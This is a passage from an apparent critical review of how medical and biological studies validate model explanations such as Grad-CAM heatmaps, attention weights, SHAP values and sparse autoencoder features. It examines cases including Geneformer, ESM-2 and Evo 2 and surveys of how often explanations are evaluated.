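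But the features rarely matched what is known about gene regulation. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one of 100 genes. In 92 cases, at least one feature changed. Of the 100 genes, 48 produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The changed features matched the known targets of only three of these factors, or about 6%, while the study's standard for success was 30%. Training the SAEs on a wider range of tissues raised the number to five, but three factors that had matched before no longer did.

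Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer, not the SAE, is the bottleneck. The wider training data make one other explanation less likely, but the laboratory tests had shown that an SAE can miss information for other reasons. The regulatory test was also limited, with 20 cells per gene and an average of 2.5 changed features to match against an incomplete database. The test shows that these features are a poor guide to regulation, but it is weaker evidence about what Geneformer has learned.

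The positive claims deserve as much scrutiny. The study states that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. But Kendiukhov had given each of the 18 layers an SAE with 4,608 features, of which 419 in total were never active:

$$18\times 4{,}608-419=82{,}525$$

Each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, so the ratio of features to dimensions within a layer is 4, which was a setting of the SAE. The number of features is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts Geneformer represents.

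The evidence for superposition has a similar weakness. Kendiukhov compared the features in each layer with the 50 main axes found by singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising data along perpendicular directions. A feature counted as matching an axis if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, and 99.8% of features matched none. But the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, so only about two can be that close to any one axis. At most about 100 of the roughly 4,600 features in a layer could therefore have matched, and about 98% would have failed whatever the network had learned. None of the reported controls used a network or an SAE with random weights, which work in machine-learning labs had by then shown to be the more informative comparison.

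*Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026), from the CAIRN Institute, a small research organisation, reports a similar divide in a model of DNA. The institute tested an SAE that Goodfire had built for Evo 2, a model trained on 128,000 genomes. A classifier using the SAE's features separated plant DNA from animal DNA perfectly, but it could not tell genes that a regulator switches on from genes that the regulator switches off. Its AUROC on that task was 0.506 in thale cress and 0.570 in humans, with 50 genes of each kind. The institute notes that the DNA in front of a gene may not contain this information, in which case no method could have found it there.

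### Checking attributions against a known network

Nobody knows the complete regulatory network of a real cell, so none of these tests could check an explanation against it. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they had specified. They trained scGPT, with an added prediction module, on these cells, then used LRP to work out how much each input contributed to the predicted effect of disturbing a gene.

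They first tried LRP on real blood and brain cells, where the task was to identify each cell's type. The genes with the highest relevance matched known marker genes for that type much better than the most active genes did. For blood cell subtypes, the match was closer when the prediction was correct.

The simulated cells gave a more mixed result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the attributions with random-weight models and with 999 rewired copies of the true network. Each copy kept every gene's number of regulators and targets but shuffled which genes they were. With full knowledge of the true network, the relevance of the disturbed gene's own activity identified its direct targets slightly but significantly better than chance. It did not show whether the effect was to raise or lower a target's activity. The relevance of the signal marking the disturbed gene did about as well as reading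 off the model's predictions.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated a more realistic case, in which a biologist knows the regulatory links for only the six genes that change most after each disturbance. The attributions easily beat two ordinary controls: random target genes, and attributions swapped between disturbances. No method had a significant advantage over the rewired networks. The attributions had identified the genes that react strongly, but not which of them the disturbed gene controls directly. A researcher who ran only the first two controls could have claimed to have discovered regulatory links, and the paper warns against reading the attributions that way.

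They see more promise in LRP for debugging. Predictions were better for disturbances whose signal received a larger share of the relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.90, or 0.67 after allowing for simple properties of the output. This result comes from one model of a small artificial network, and by one error measure the model did worse than always predicting the average response.

They cite Kendiukhov's attention study under its July 2026 journal title, which doesn't mention co-expression. The new title claims only that attention scores add nothing to single-gene features when predicting the targets of a disturbance, which is what the study's results support.

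### How long the tests took to arrive

Earlier tests may exist in some of these fields, so the intervals are upper limits.

| Laboratory caveat | Applied field | Test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps may not depend on what a network has learned (October 2018) | Skin images | Young and colleagues, August 2019 | 10 months |
| | Chest X-rays | Arun and colleagues, June 2020 | 1 year 8 months |
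| | Attributions in cell models | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, November 2026 | 8 years |
| Attention weights may not explain a prediction (February 2019) | Clinical notes | Jain and colleagues, April 2019 | 2 months |
| | Clinical time series | Yadav and Subbian, June 2025 | 6 years 4 months |
| | Cell models | Kendiukhov, February 2026 | 7 years |
| An SAE may find patterns that the model does not use (autumn 2023) | Cell models | Kendiukhov, March 2026 | About 2½ years |

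Two of the shorter intervals were for tests involving people who had originally raised the caveat: Jain and Wallace for clinical notes, and Adebayo for X-rays. Yadav and Subbian's test came much later, although hospitals' time-series models had used attention throughout. The intervals for cell models are long partly because the models are new. The papers introducing Geneformer and scGPT date from 2023 and 2024, so two to three years is a fairer figure for attention in these models.

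Journal publication added further delay. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, the chest X-ray study, appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, three years after the laboratory paper. Many radiologists would have had little reason to see the study sooner.

There is little sign that the local tests changed practice more than the original papers had. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, still described attention designed for interpretability as routine in models of patient records, more than two years after the test on clinical notes. *Learning to predict in-hospital mortality risk in the intensive care unit* (2022) goes further, presenting the measurements in the coloured areas of an attention map as having contributed more than other factors "to the patient's death", which turns a statement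 about a model into one about a patient. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) recommends that future work compare attention patterns with medical knowledge, but concludes overall that attention enhances interpretability. Ten months after Yadav and Subbian's paper, *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) listed phrases from nurses' notes with their attention weights under the heading of interpretability.

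These single examples can't show how common the practice is, and a few papers are more careful. A 2024 tuberculosis study, *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to the chest X-rays of people moving to the United States. It called this step "primarily exploratory" because the researchers had no expert-drawn boxes to compare with the heatmaps. Such boxes would have tested localisation, at which XRAI had done best, but not whether the heatmaps depended on the trained weights, a test XRAI had failed.

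In 2025 a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps of three-dimensional scans for *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*. Of the Grad-CAM maps, 37 marked the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The study's own attention maps did better, and it took this as evidence of better explainability, but the radiologist had judged only whether the maps pointed to the lesion.

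## What published medical papers say about their explanations

In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed 187 papers, selected by a fixed rule, that apply an AI model to a practical problem in any field, including medicine, and call the model explainable or interpretable. In 152 of these papers (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanation in any way.

Mainali and Weber set a low bar. They accepted any experiment that assessed the quality of the explanations, even a case study. The rate varied with the method:

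| Explanation method | Papers | No evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| A combination, such as SHAP and LIME | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| A new method proposed in the paper | 49 | 33 | 67% |

Researchers who used off-the-shelf SHAP tested it least often, and those who proposed their own method tested most often, though two thirds of this second group also published no evaluation. The difference fits MacKenzie's suggestion that users of a technology are more certain of it than its makers. It may also arise because researchers introducing a method have to persuade reviewers that it works, while those using SHAP to explain a model of hospital readmissions mainly have to show that the model predicts readmissions.

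Mainali and Weber based the 81% on papers from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned SHAP or LIME, which they found through Scopus, a large index of academic literature. Both methods come as easy-to-use software, which attracts people who want an explanation but don't research explanation methods, so the share may be lower among applied papers in general. The figure is also weak evidence about papers that use Grad-CAM or attention. Mainali alone judged the full texts, so the borderline decisions depend on one person.

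They also dropped 201 of the 487 papers they found because these were not open access. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the missing papers had survived the later checks at the same rate as the rest, they would have added about 134 papers. If every one of those had evaluated its explanation, the share without an evaluation would have been

$$\frac{152}{187+134}\approx 47\%$$

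That assumption is absurdly generous, and nearly half the papers would still have no evaluation.

### The 0.7% figure

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or something similar. They searched the same titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people and read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic. Of the other 237, 128 reported some kind of study with people, which is 54% of the relevant papers they read and 0.7% of all the papers they found.

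The smaller percentage is calculated as if none of the 18,001 unread papers had a human evaluation. The search for human testing required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", "participants", "clinician" or "radiologist". An abstract that mentioned "a user study with twelve radiologists" would not have matched on those words, even though it describes human testing, so the 128 papers are a minimum. The larger total is also too broad, because the search returned papers about transparent AI that may not propose any explanation method.

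Suh and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria were imprecise, but argued that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7%. The earlier surveys they cite suggest that the error could be larger. Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated their method with users. Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on one branch of AI, and Miller and colleagues found none in 23 workshop papers from 2017. These samples are much smaller and cover different parts of the field, but the researchers examined the papers themselves. The title's "fewer than 1%" treats papers that don't mention human testing in their abstracts as papers that did none, which is the kind of change in wording that this research is meant to expose.

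The two surveys also measured different things. A study with people can show that they understand or like an explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model. In some of the 128 papers, researchers asked people little more than whether they thought the output was explainable, and 13 of the papers did not report how many people took part. Under the rules used by Suh's group, a paper would count as validated if three doctors approved of some heatmaps, but not if it included a randomisation test and no human study.

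### Counts from medical reviews

Medical reviewers have mostly counted how often researchers use explanation methods, and have less often checked whether researchers test them. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reviewed 76 studies that applied such methods to patient records in table form. SHAP appeared in 63 of them (83%). The review included only studies that used an explanation method, so the 83% is SHAP's share among researchers who explain their models, not among all who build them. The review's counts for less common methods vary from passage to passage. For example, it reports 8, 11 or 15 studies using partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one variable.

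Reviews that start from a disease give a better idea of how common explanations are. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found an explanation method in 47 of 127 studies that used ordinary photographs of the mouth (37%). Grad-CAM appeared in 31, attention maps in five, other saliency maps in three and SHAP in three. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) found explicit explanation methods in only 16 of 169 studies of kidney disease (9%). These rates differ too much to justify quoting a single figure for medicine. A single reviewer selected the oral cancer studies, and the kidney team searched only one database.

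In the oral cancer studies, explanations were much more common than some basic checks. Only 11 of the 127 studies tested the model on data from another source, and 13 explicitly kept all of a patient's photographs together in either the training or the test data. Twenty-seven studies used the same public collection of 131 photographs, which has no patient identifiers or biopsy results. If a network has learned to recognise the patients or cameras in such a small collection, it will be useless on photographs from elsewhere, even if its heatmaps are perfectly faithful to the model.

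The use of explanation methods has clearly grown. Caterson and colleagues cite one review that found only five patient-record studies using general-purpose, post-hoc methods up to 2019, and another, with different search rules, that found 71 up to 2021. There is much less evidence about testing. Caterson's group found little critical appraisal of the methods in studies published up to June 2023, and Mainali and Weber pooled all their years together. Neither paper shows whether testing has become more common over time. In 2026 Goodmaker and colleagues were still recommending that researchers evaluate explanations for clinical validity as well as "visual plausibility".

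### How a test for rejecting methods became an endorsement

These counts don't show what happens when an applied researcher has read the laboratory paper and cites it. One example, which can't establish a general rate, is a citation in *Exploring interpretability in deep learning prediction of successful ablation therapy* (Ogbomo-Harmitt, Muffoletto and colleagues, 2023). The therapy treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying small areas of heart tissue that trigger or sustain it. The researchers simulated three strategies for choosing those areas, using flattened maps of the heart's left atrium made from MRI scans. They trained a network to predict which strategies would work on each map, then applied Grad-CAM, LIME and an occlusion method that covers parts of the image.

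When Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in their paper, they cited the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues had written that a method which fails the tests is "incapable of supporting tasks that require explanations that are faithful to the model". Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues kept most of this wording but reversed its meaning, writing that the study demonstrated that Grad-CAM's maps "could support tasks that require explanations that are faithful to the model".

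The original argument has two premises:

1. If a method fails the tests, it cannot support tasks that need a faithful explanation.
2. Grad-CAM passed the tests.

Nothing follows from these about whether Grad-CAM can support such tasks. The first premise is equivalent to the statement that any method able to support these tasks will pass:

$$\text{fails}\Rightarrow\text{unsuitable}\qquad\text{is the same as}\qquad\text{suitable}\Rightarrow\text{passes}$$

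The ablation paper needs the arrow to run the other way:

$$\text{passes}\Rightarrow\text{suitable}$$

This treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Adebayo's group had written that after a failure "we can safely reject the method", but gave no rule for accepting a method that passes.

"Demonstrated" comes before "could support", and no qualification follows, so the sentence seems to claim more than that nobody has ruled Grad-CAM out, though a generous reader could take it that way. The original wording from Adebayo's group also makes the mistake easy. Their list of contributions puts the item about failing methods directly after the item reporting that Grad-CAM passed, so a hurried reader can easily infer that methods that pass can do what failing methods can't.

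The citation depends on a second assumption, that a pass in one setting holds in another. Adebayo's group had tested Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. The heart study used a small network with four convolutional layers and pictures of flattened atria. Yona and Greenfeld had shown in 2021 that the test's outcome depends on the data and the task, and pointed out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. Rerunning the test on the heart network would have addressed the change of setting but not the reversed logic.

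As well as relying on the citation, Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues checked whether the highlighted areas coincided with the tissue each simulated treatment had destroyed. The network had never been given these locations. For one strategy, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas contained 71% of the treated tissue, against 62% for LIME and 53% for occlusion. The researchers took this overlap as a sign that the network used the regions that sustain the arrhythmia.

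The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The intersection over union for the same strategy was only 0.20. Together, the two averages imply that the highlighted area was roughly three times the size of the treated area, and an area that large will contain much of the treated tissue by chance. A comparison with a fixed or random map, like the one in Arun's chest X-ray study, would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance. Another strategy treats the border of scarred tissue. That border is also an edge in the image, so an edge detector with no access to the network would probably have scored well there.

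The overlap scores were similar whether the network's prediction was right or wrong, which should have raised more doubt about the maps. Ogbomo-Harmitt and colleagues concluded that interpretability and accuracy have no clear relationship, but this assumes that overlap with the treated tissue measures interpretability. The maps may instead pick out scarred tissue regardless of how the network reached its answer, which would fit the data equally well.

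### Papers that keep the caveat or run the test

Some recent authors correctly state the limits of their explanations. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, trained three networks to sort images of blood cells into nine types, including the immature cells found in leukaemia. They wrote that agreement with experts cannot establish that Grad-CAM is faithful to a network's decision process, and called it "an indicator of plausibility and a clinical communication aid". In the abstract, they also say that they did not interpret the Grad-CAM maps as causal explanations.

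The rest of the paper isn't always consistent with this. Earlier, they wrote that the heatmaps let them "verify that the model is looking at biologically relevant features" and not at artefacts or background. Heatmaps can do that only if they accurately show what the model uses. They also sorted the test images by whether the heatmap and the prediction were correct. When the prediction was right but the heatmap was wrong, they concluded that the network had relied on spurious correlations. The heatmap might equally have misrepresented a network that was using the right evidence, as with the pacemakers on chest X-rays.

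Mehmood and colleagues did far more checking than most. On average, 95% of the heatmap's total brightness fell inside the cell, and three specialists rated 150 maps. But each picture shows a single cropped cell, so a map that didn't depend on the network could also fall mostly on the cell. The numbers in the error analysis are also inconsistent. The two categories with an incorrect heatmap make up 0.9% and 0.6% of 3,205 images, or about 48 images in total, yet the paper breaks down the causes of 110 such cases. The warning about plausibility is a better guide to Grad-CAM than the measurements are.

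A few applied teams run the randomisation test themselves, as Adebayo's group recommended. Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, ran it on three networks trained on children's chest X-rays. They randomised the convolutional layers from the top down and used structural similarity to compare the Grad-CAM maps before and after. For one network the scores fell to between 0.09 and 0.48, and the other two showed similar drops. They concluded that Grad-CAM "reliably reflects the learned representations" of the networks.

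The conclusion goes too far for the same reason as the citation in the heart study. Ouerhani and colleagues partly recognised this, noting that the test does not check whether the explanations are consistent or coherent. But in their list of contributions, they present the test as verifying that the explanations "faithfully reflect the model's decision-making process".

The test was also small because the procedure takes a lot of computing. The researchers used four X-rays per network, all correctly classified. They gave no comparison value, such as the similarity between the maps of two different patients, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.48 is low. Binder's group had found that noisy maps also get low similarity scores.

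More basically, the tested heatmaps don't describe the system the paper recommends. That system passes 1,000 selected features from each of two networks to a separate classifier, which reached 97.6% accuracy. The Grad-CAM maps come from the individual networks, so even a perfectly faithful map leaves out the feature selection and the final decision. Mainali and Weber would presumably have counted a paper like this among those that evaluated their explanations. That would be right by their definition, but a paper can meet it and still make claims that go beyond its evaluation.

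The three networks highlighted different parts of the same X-rays. Ouerhani and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks had learned complementary features worth combining. Arun's group had counted the same kind of disagreement against a method, and the disagreement alone supports neither interpretation. Ouerhani's team also tested the networks on three published X-rays of adults with tuberculosis, on which experts had marked the signs of disease with arrows. Two of the networks missed a cavity in one lung. The researchers suggested that the arrows might have interfered, which is possible, but three marked X-rays of a different disease in a different age group provide little evidence.

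### From an important variable to a risk factor

Authors who use heatmaps tend to overstate how well the explanation matches the model. With SHAP, the more common risk is treating a correct statement about the model as a statement about patients. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 patient-record studies and found that most emphasised using explanation methods for causal reasoning, though they don't give an exact number. This was especially true of the COVID-19 studies, which dated from a time when doctors knew little about the disease.

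An invented example shows how far a SHAP value can be from a cause. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill, and doctors give a certain drug to all of those and to nobody else. Of the severely ill patients, 30% die with the drug, and 50% would die without it. Of the mildly ill patients, 10% die. A model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will predict a 30% risk for treated patients and 10% for the others, an average of 20%. With a single input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average:

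$$\phi_{\text{drug}} = 30\% - 20\% = +10\ \text{percentage points}$$

The value is correct, because having received the drug does raise the model's prediction by 10 points. But the drug lowers the risk of the patients who take it by 20 points, so withdrawing it as a risk factor would kill people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case with real data, in which a model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying.

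Medical authors also use "risk factor" for something that predicts a disease, whether or not it causes it. A SHAP chart can suggest possible risk factors in this sense, provided that the model predicts well on new patients and the variable comes before the disease. The second condition often fails. Suleiman and colleagues found that 122 of their 169 kidney studies classified disease that was already present, though papers in this field often call the task prediction. Only 46 clearly included a forecast of a later outcome. Doctors assess kidney disease largely from blood creatinine. If a model uses today's creatinine to reproduce today's diagnosis, SHAP may well rank creatinine first, but that ranking mostly reflects how doctors define the disease and gives no information about who will develop it.

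Surrogate models show especially clearly how claims about a model become claims about patients. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that a researcher trains to imitate the predictions of a complicated one. Caterson's group describe a 2022 study by Vyas and colleagues, who used a decision tree to explain a random forest (a combination of many trees) that diagnosed dementia and graded its severity. From the tree, Vyas and colleagues concluded that if people fail to name all three animals in a memory questionnaire, "they have a 95% chance of developing dementia". The forest only approximates the patients and the tree only approximates the forest, but the sentence mentions neither approximation. The word "developing" also suggests a forecast, although the model's task was diagnosis.

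Researchers can measure how well a surrogate imitates the original. If $f$ is the complicated model's prediction for each patient, $g$ the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (f-g)^2}{\sum (f-\bar f)^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect imitation. Among the studies that used surrogates, the reviewers found just one that reported it. Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtained 0.68 for one model and 0.57 for another, a random forest. At 0.57, the typical gap between the surrogate and the forest is about $\sqrt{1-0.57}\approx 0.66$ times the spread of the forest's own predictions. A tree that inaccurate can't justify the forest's decision about any particular patient. Zhang's group at least gave readers the number they needed to see this.

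Banerjee and colleagues (2021) treated a surprising explanation as a reason to distrust their data. They examined how changing a patient's details would alter a model's predictions of death among people with severe mental illness. One result made no medical sense, and they took it as a sign of bias in the dataset. This approach rightly treats the explanation as a description of what the model learned from its records, and uses it to find a fault. Its weakness is that researchers who reject only the results that surprise them will miss plausible errors.

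Caterson and colleagues found that only one of the studies using SHAP or LIME reported the settings that users have to choose, even though different settings can give different explanations of the same prediction. This figure may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the studies most often used models built from decision trees, for which the SHAP software has a faster method with fewer settings. But even that method requires a decision about how to treat absent variables. Sun and colleagues (2022) found that SHAP and LIME gave similar explanations and took this as support for their stability. The reviewers replied that some agreement is to be expected, because in practice software often calculates SHAP values with a version of LIME. This is true of Kernel SHAP but not of the method for trees, so the value of the comparison depends on which method Sun and colleagues used.

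### Whether doctors need faithful explanations

All this criticism assumes that faithfulness matters to a hospital, and some researchers think the demand for explanations is itself a mistake. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known statement of this view in medicine in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, arguing that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap on a chest X-ray marks a region but does not indicate what in that region mattered. The doctor supplies the missing reason, and is likely to choose a sensible one. If the region contains a patch of pneumonia, the doctor will naturally assume the network responded to it, but the network might have responded to the outline of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner.

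They recommended testing a model's performance thoroughly, both on its original population and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. They thought explanation methods could still help find faults in a model and audit it. The philosopher Alex London had made a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that good evidence that a treatment works can justify using it even when nobody can explain why it works, and that the same should hold for a model's predictions.

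The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug stays the same from one hospital to the next, while a model's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a new mix of patients. Validation also measures average performance, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. A doctor who disagrees with a model that is right 90% of the time can't tell from that figure whether the model is wrong about this patient. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argued for models simple enough to understand directly, which often predict about as well as black-box models on data in table form. Simple models are harder to build for images, because nobody can read a diagnosis from a short list of pixel weights.

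Amann and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, weighed the arguments for and against explanations in a system that listens to emergency calls and detects cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision and how well its developers have validated it. An emergency dispatcher with seconds to act has little use for a chart of contributing words, while a committee deciding whether to buy the system has more time and different questions. Suh and colleagues add that somebody has to understand the explanation, a condition that tests of faithfulness leave out. A faithful explanation is of little help on the ward if no doctor can follow it.

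The disagreement about individual patients depends partly on whether an explanation helps to identify wrong predictions. The two Grad-CAM studies above reached different results. In the heart study, overlap with the treated tissue was about the same for right and wrong predictions. In the blood-cell study, the heatmaps were much more spread out when the network was wrong, with an average score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is completely diffuse, against 0.44 when it was right. This gives some support for showing doctors the heatmap, but a plain confidence score might give most of the same warning, because the spread followed the model's confidence very closely (correlation −0.91). Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether the heatmap adds anything to the confidence score. All the images came from 16 patients. For 6 of the 15 wrong predictions shown to specialists, the heatmap left their trust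 unchanged or increased it.

The thorough validation that Ghassemi and colleagues prefer to explanations is also rare. Among the oral cancer studies, 11 of 127 tested the model on outside data and none evaluated it prospectively in a clinic. Among the kidney studies, 21 of 169 used data from another place or an independent group of patients, and 12 checked whether predicted risks matched actual rates. For most of these models, a hospital would have neither a tested explanation nor good evidence that the predictions are accurate for its own patients.

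## From model feature to discovery claim in biology

Doctors mostly want an explanation so that they can check a prediction. Biologists who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models of proteins or DNA often also hope to learn new biology. Such a model has processed far more sequences than any person could read and may have picked up patterns that no biologist knows about, so some of the features an SAE finds might be discoveries. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, call this "studying the model to study the biology".

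A feature that is active on a consistent kind of sequence is only initial evidence for a biological discovery, because the model may not use the feature and the pattern may come from how people collected the data.

### Matching features to known protein biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model is trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind. That version has six layers, each of which represents an amino acid with 320 numbers, and each SAE had 10,240 features. Protein researchers can check such features against Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database that marks where regions such as binding sites and functional domains lie in each protein. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation.

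They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a feature's activity that falls inside the annotation) and recall $R$ (the share of the annotation that the feature covers). One feature was active at just two positions in a type of domain hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active anywhere else, but its score was terrible:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.011}{1+0.011}\approx 0.02$$

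Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, treating a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. The feature had found all 45 such domains in the test data, and its F1 score rose to 1. The change is reasonable, since the feature is clearly related to these domains. But a high score now means that a feature reliably indicates the presence of a domain. A short sequence pattern that occurs only in that protein family would score just as well.

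By this measure, up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. Simon and Zou called the difference "strong evidence for information storage in superposition". The raw counts exaggerate it, because each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons:

$$\frac{2{,}548}{10{,}240}\approx 25\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{46}{320}\approx 14\%$$

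The number of different concepts matched is a better argument, with 143 for the features and 15 for the neurons, although having more features also gives more chances of a match. The neurons were also tested for concepts only at the upper end of their range, and Cammarata's later figures for a language model suggest that the lower end often has a separate function.

The best part of the study is its random baseline, for which Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the result. These SAEs had just as many features, and hundreds of the features matched single types of amino acid, but none matched a more complex biological concept. The matches to complex concepts in the real model must therefore depend on something ESM-2 learned. The baseline does not test the SAE, which was still fully trained. Korznikov's group later kept the model and randomised parts of the SAE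 instead, and the scores barely fell. Simon and Zou therefore have good evidence that ESM-2 contains information about binding sites and domains, but weaker evidence that the features are the units in which ESM-2 stores it.

Simon and Zou also tested a few of the features to see whether ESM-2 uses them. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. When they increased features for this pattern at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Increasing features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were increased. The result is small, as Simon and Zou acknowledged, but it shows that the pattern features have a causal effect on the model's predictions.

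Simon and Zou's claims about new biology were modest. One feature was strongly active on a protein that had no label for a Nudix motif, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every other protein that strongly activated the feature had the label, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed the motif in the unlabeled protein. An outside review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, raised the question of whether BLAST would have found the same thing. BLAST is the standard program for finding similar sequences, and biologists have used it for decades to copy labels from one protein to another. The objection doesn't make the new label wrong, but biologists may not have needed an SAE to find it. For another feature, Simon and Zou suggested binding sites that no database listed, and said these needed further validation.

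Adams and colleagues used a version of ESM-2 about 80 times larger. They classed a feature as active mainly on one family of related proteins if it predicted membership of that family with an F1 score above 0.7, and many features qualified. Linear probes trained on the SAE features did about as well as probes trained on the model's ordinary activations on three tasks, including predicting the temperature at which a protein unfolds, and did better at predicting local shape. Some of the most useful features matched known causes of heat stability. They proposed that useful features with no known function play a role in unknown mechanisms. In the title they promise "mechanistic biology", but in the abstract they promise only to "help generate hypotheses", and they kept that wording in the version they published at a leading machine-learning conference.

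Both studies mainly recovered what biologists already knew, which is what one would want from a first test. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) reviewed explanation methods for protein models in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* and sorted them by purpose. Only the "Evaluator" role, in which a method checks that a model has learned known patterns, was widely used. They found no example of the "Teacher" role, in which a method extracts general biological rules that people did not already know. They also warned that finding information inside a model doesn't imply that the model uses it.

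### The announcement of Evo 2's features

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released Evo 2, the DNA model mentioned earlier. Goodfire had trained an SAE on one of its layers and scored the features using Simon and Zou's method. According to the title of the preprint's figure on this work, interpretability "reveals DNA, RNA, protein, and organism level features". This description is confident, but it covers only what the features correspond to.

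Goodfire's announcement, *Interpreting Evo 2*, made bolder claims. Goodfire described understanding the model "with unprecedented precision" and called the work an "interpretability breakthrough". It also said one example demonstrated the model's "deep understanding" of how DNA affects the RNA and proteins made from it. In that example, features for common protein shapes and for certain RNA molecules were active in the right parts of a stretch of bacterial DNA. This shows that the features correlate with known annotations, which could happen without the model representing how DNA leads to protein. Goodfire claimed less about changing the features to design new DNA, reporting only "early signs of life". It also disclosed that it had tried several layers and concentrated on the one whose features looked most interesting at first glance, so the examples are the best available rather than typical.

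Goodfire later summarized the work on a page for potential customers, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, and added that it revealed where Evo 2's predictions reflect "real biology versus artifacts". Matching features to annotations can't establish this, because a feature may match an annotation perfectly and still play no part in a prediction.

Researchers outside the Evo 2 team have tested a feature that the team had associated with prophages across bacteria and similar organisms. Prophages are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages, as part of *LAMBDA*, a benchmark led from the US National Library of Medicine. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

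After smoothing and filtering, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.11 higher than that. The feature's score is good for a single feature that needed no labelled examples. But Lindsey and colleagues found that it doesn't work on every bacterium, as a biologist who had seen only the clean examples would expect it to.

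### An enzyme study with 16,384 ready-made labels

By 2026 some biologists were treating SAEs as an established instrument. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) has a part of its introduction headed "The sparse autoencoder breakthrough". Hu and colleagues wanted to predict the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses and read the reason from descriptions of an SAE's features. They used an SAE that another group had trained on ESMC-6B, a newer protein model. GPT-5 agents had already written a biological description for each of the SAE's 16,384 features.

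They tested the method on 974 microbial enzymes from 161 classes:

| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Patterns of three amino acids | 57.3% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% |
| BLASTp, the protein version of BLAST | 80.5% |
| SAE features, on or off plus their strength | 85.6% |

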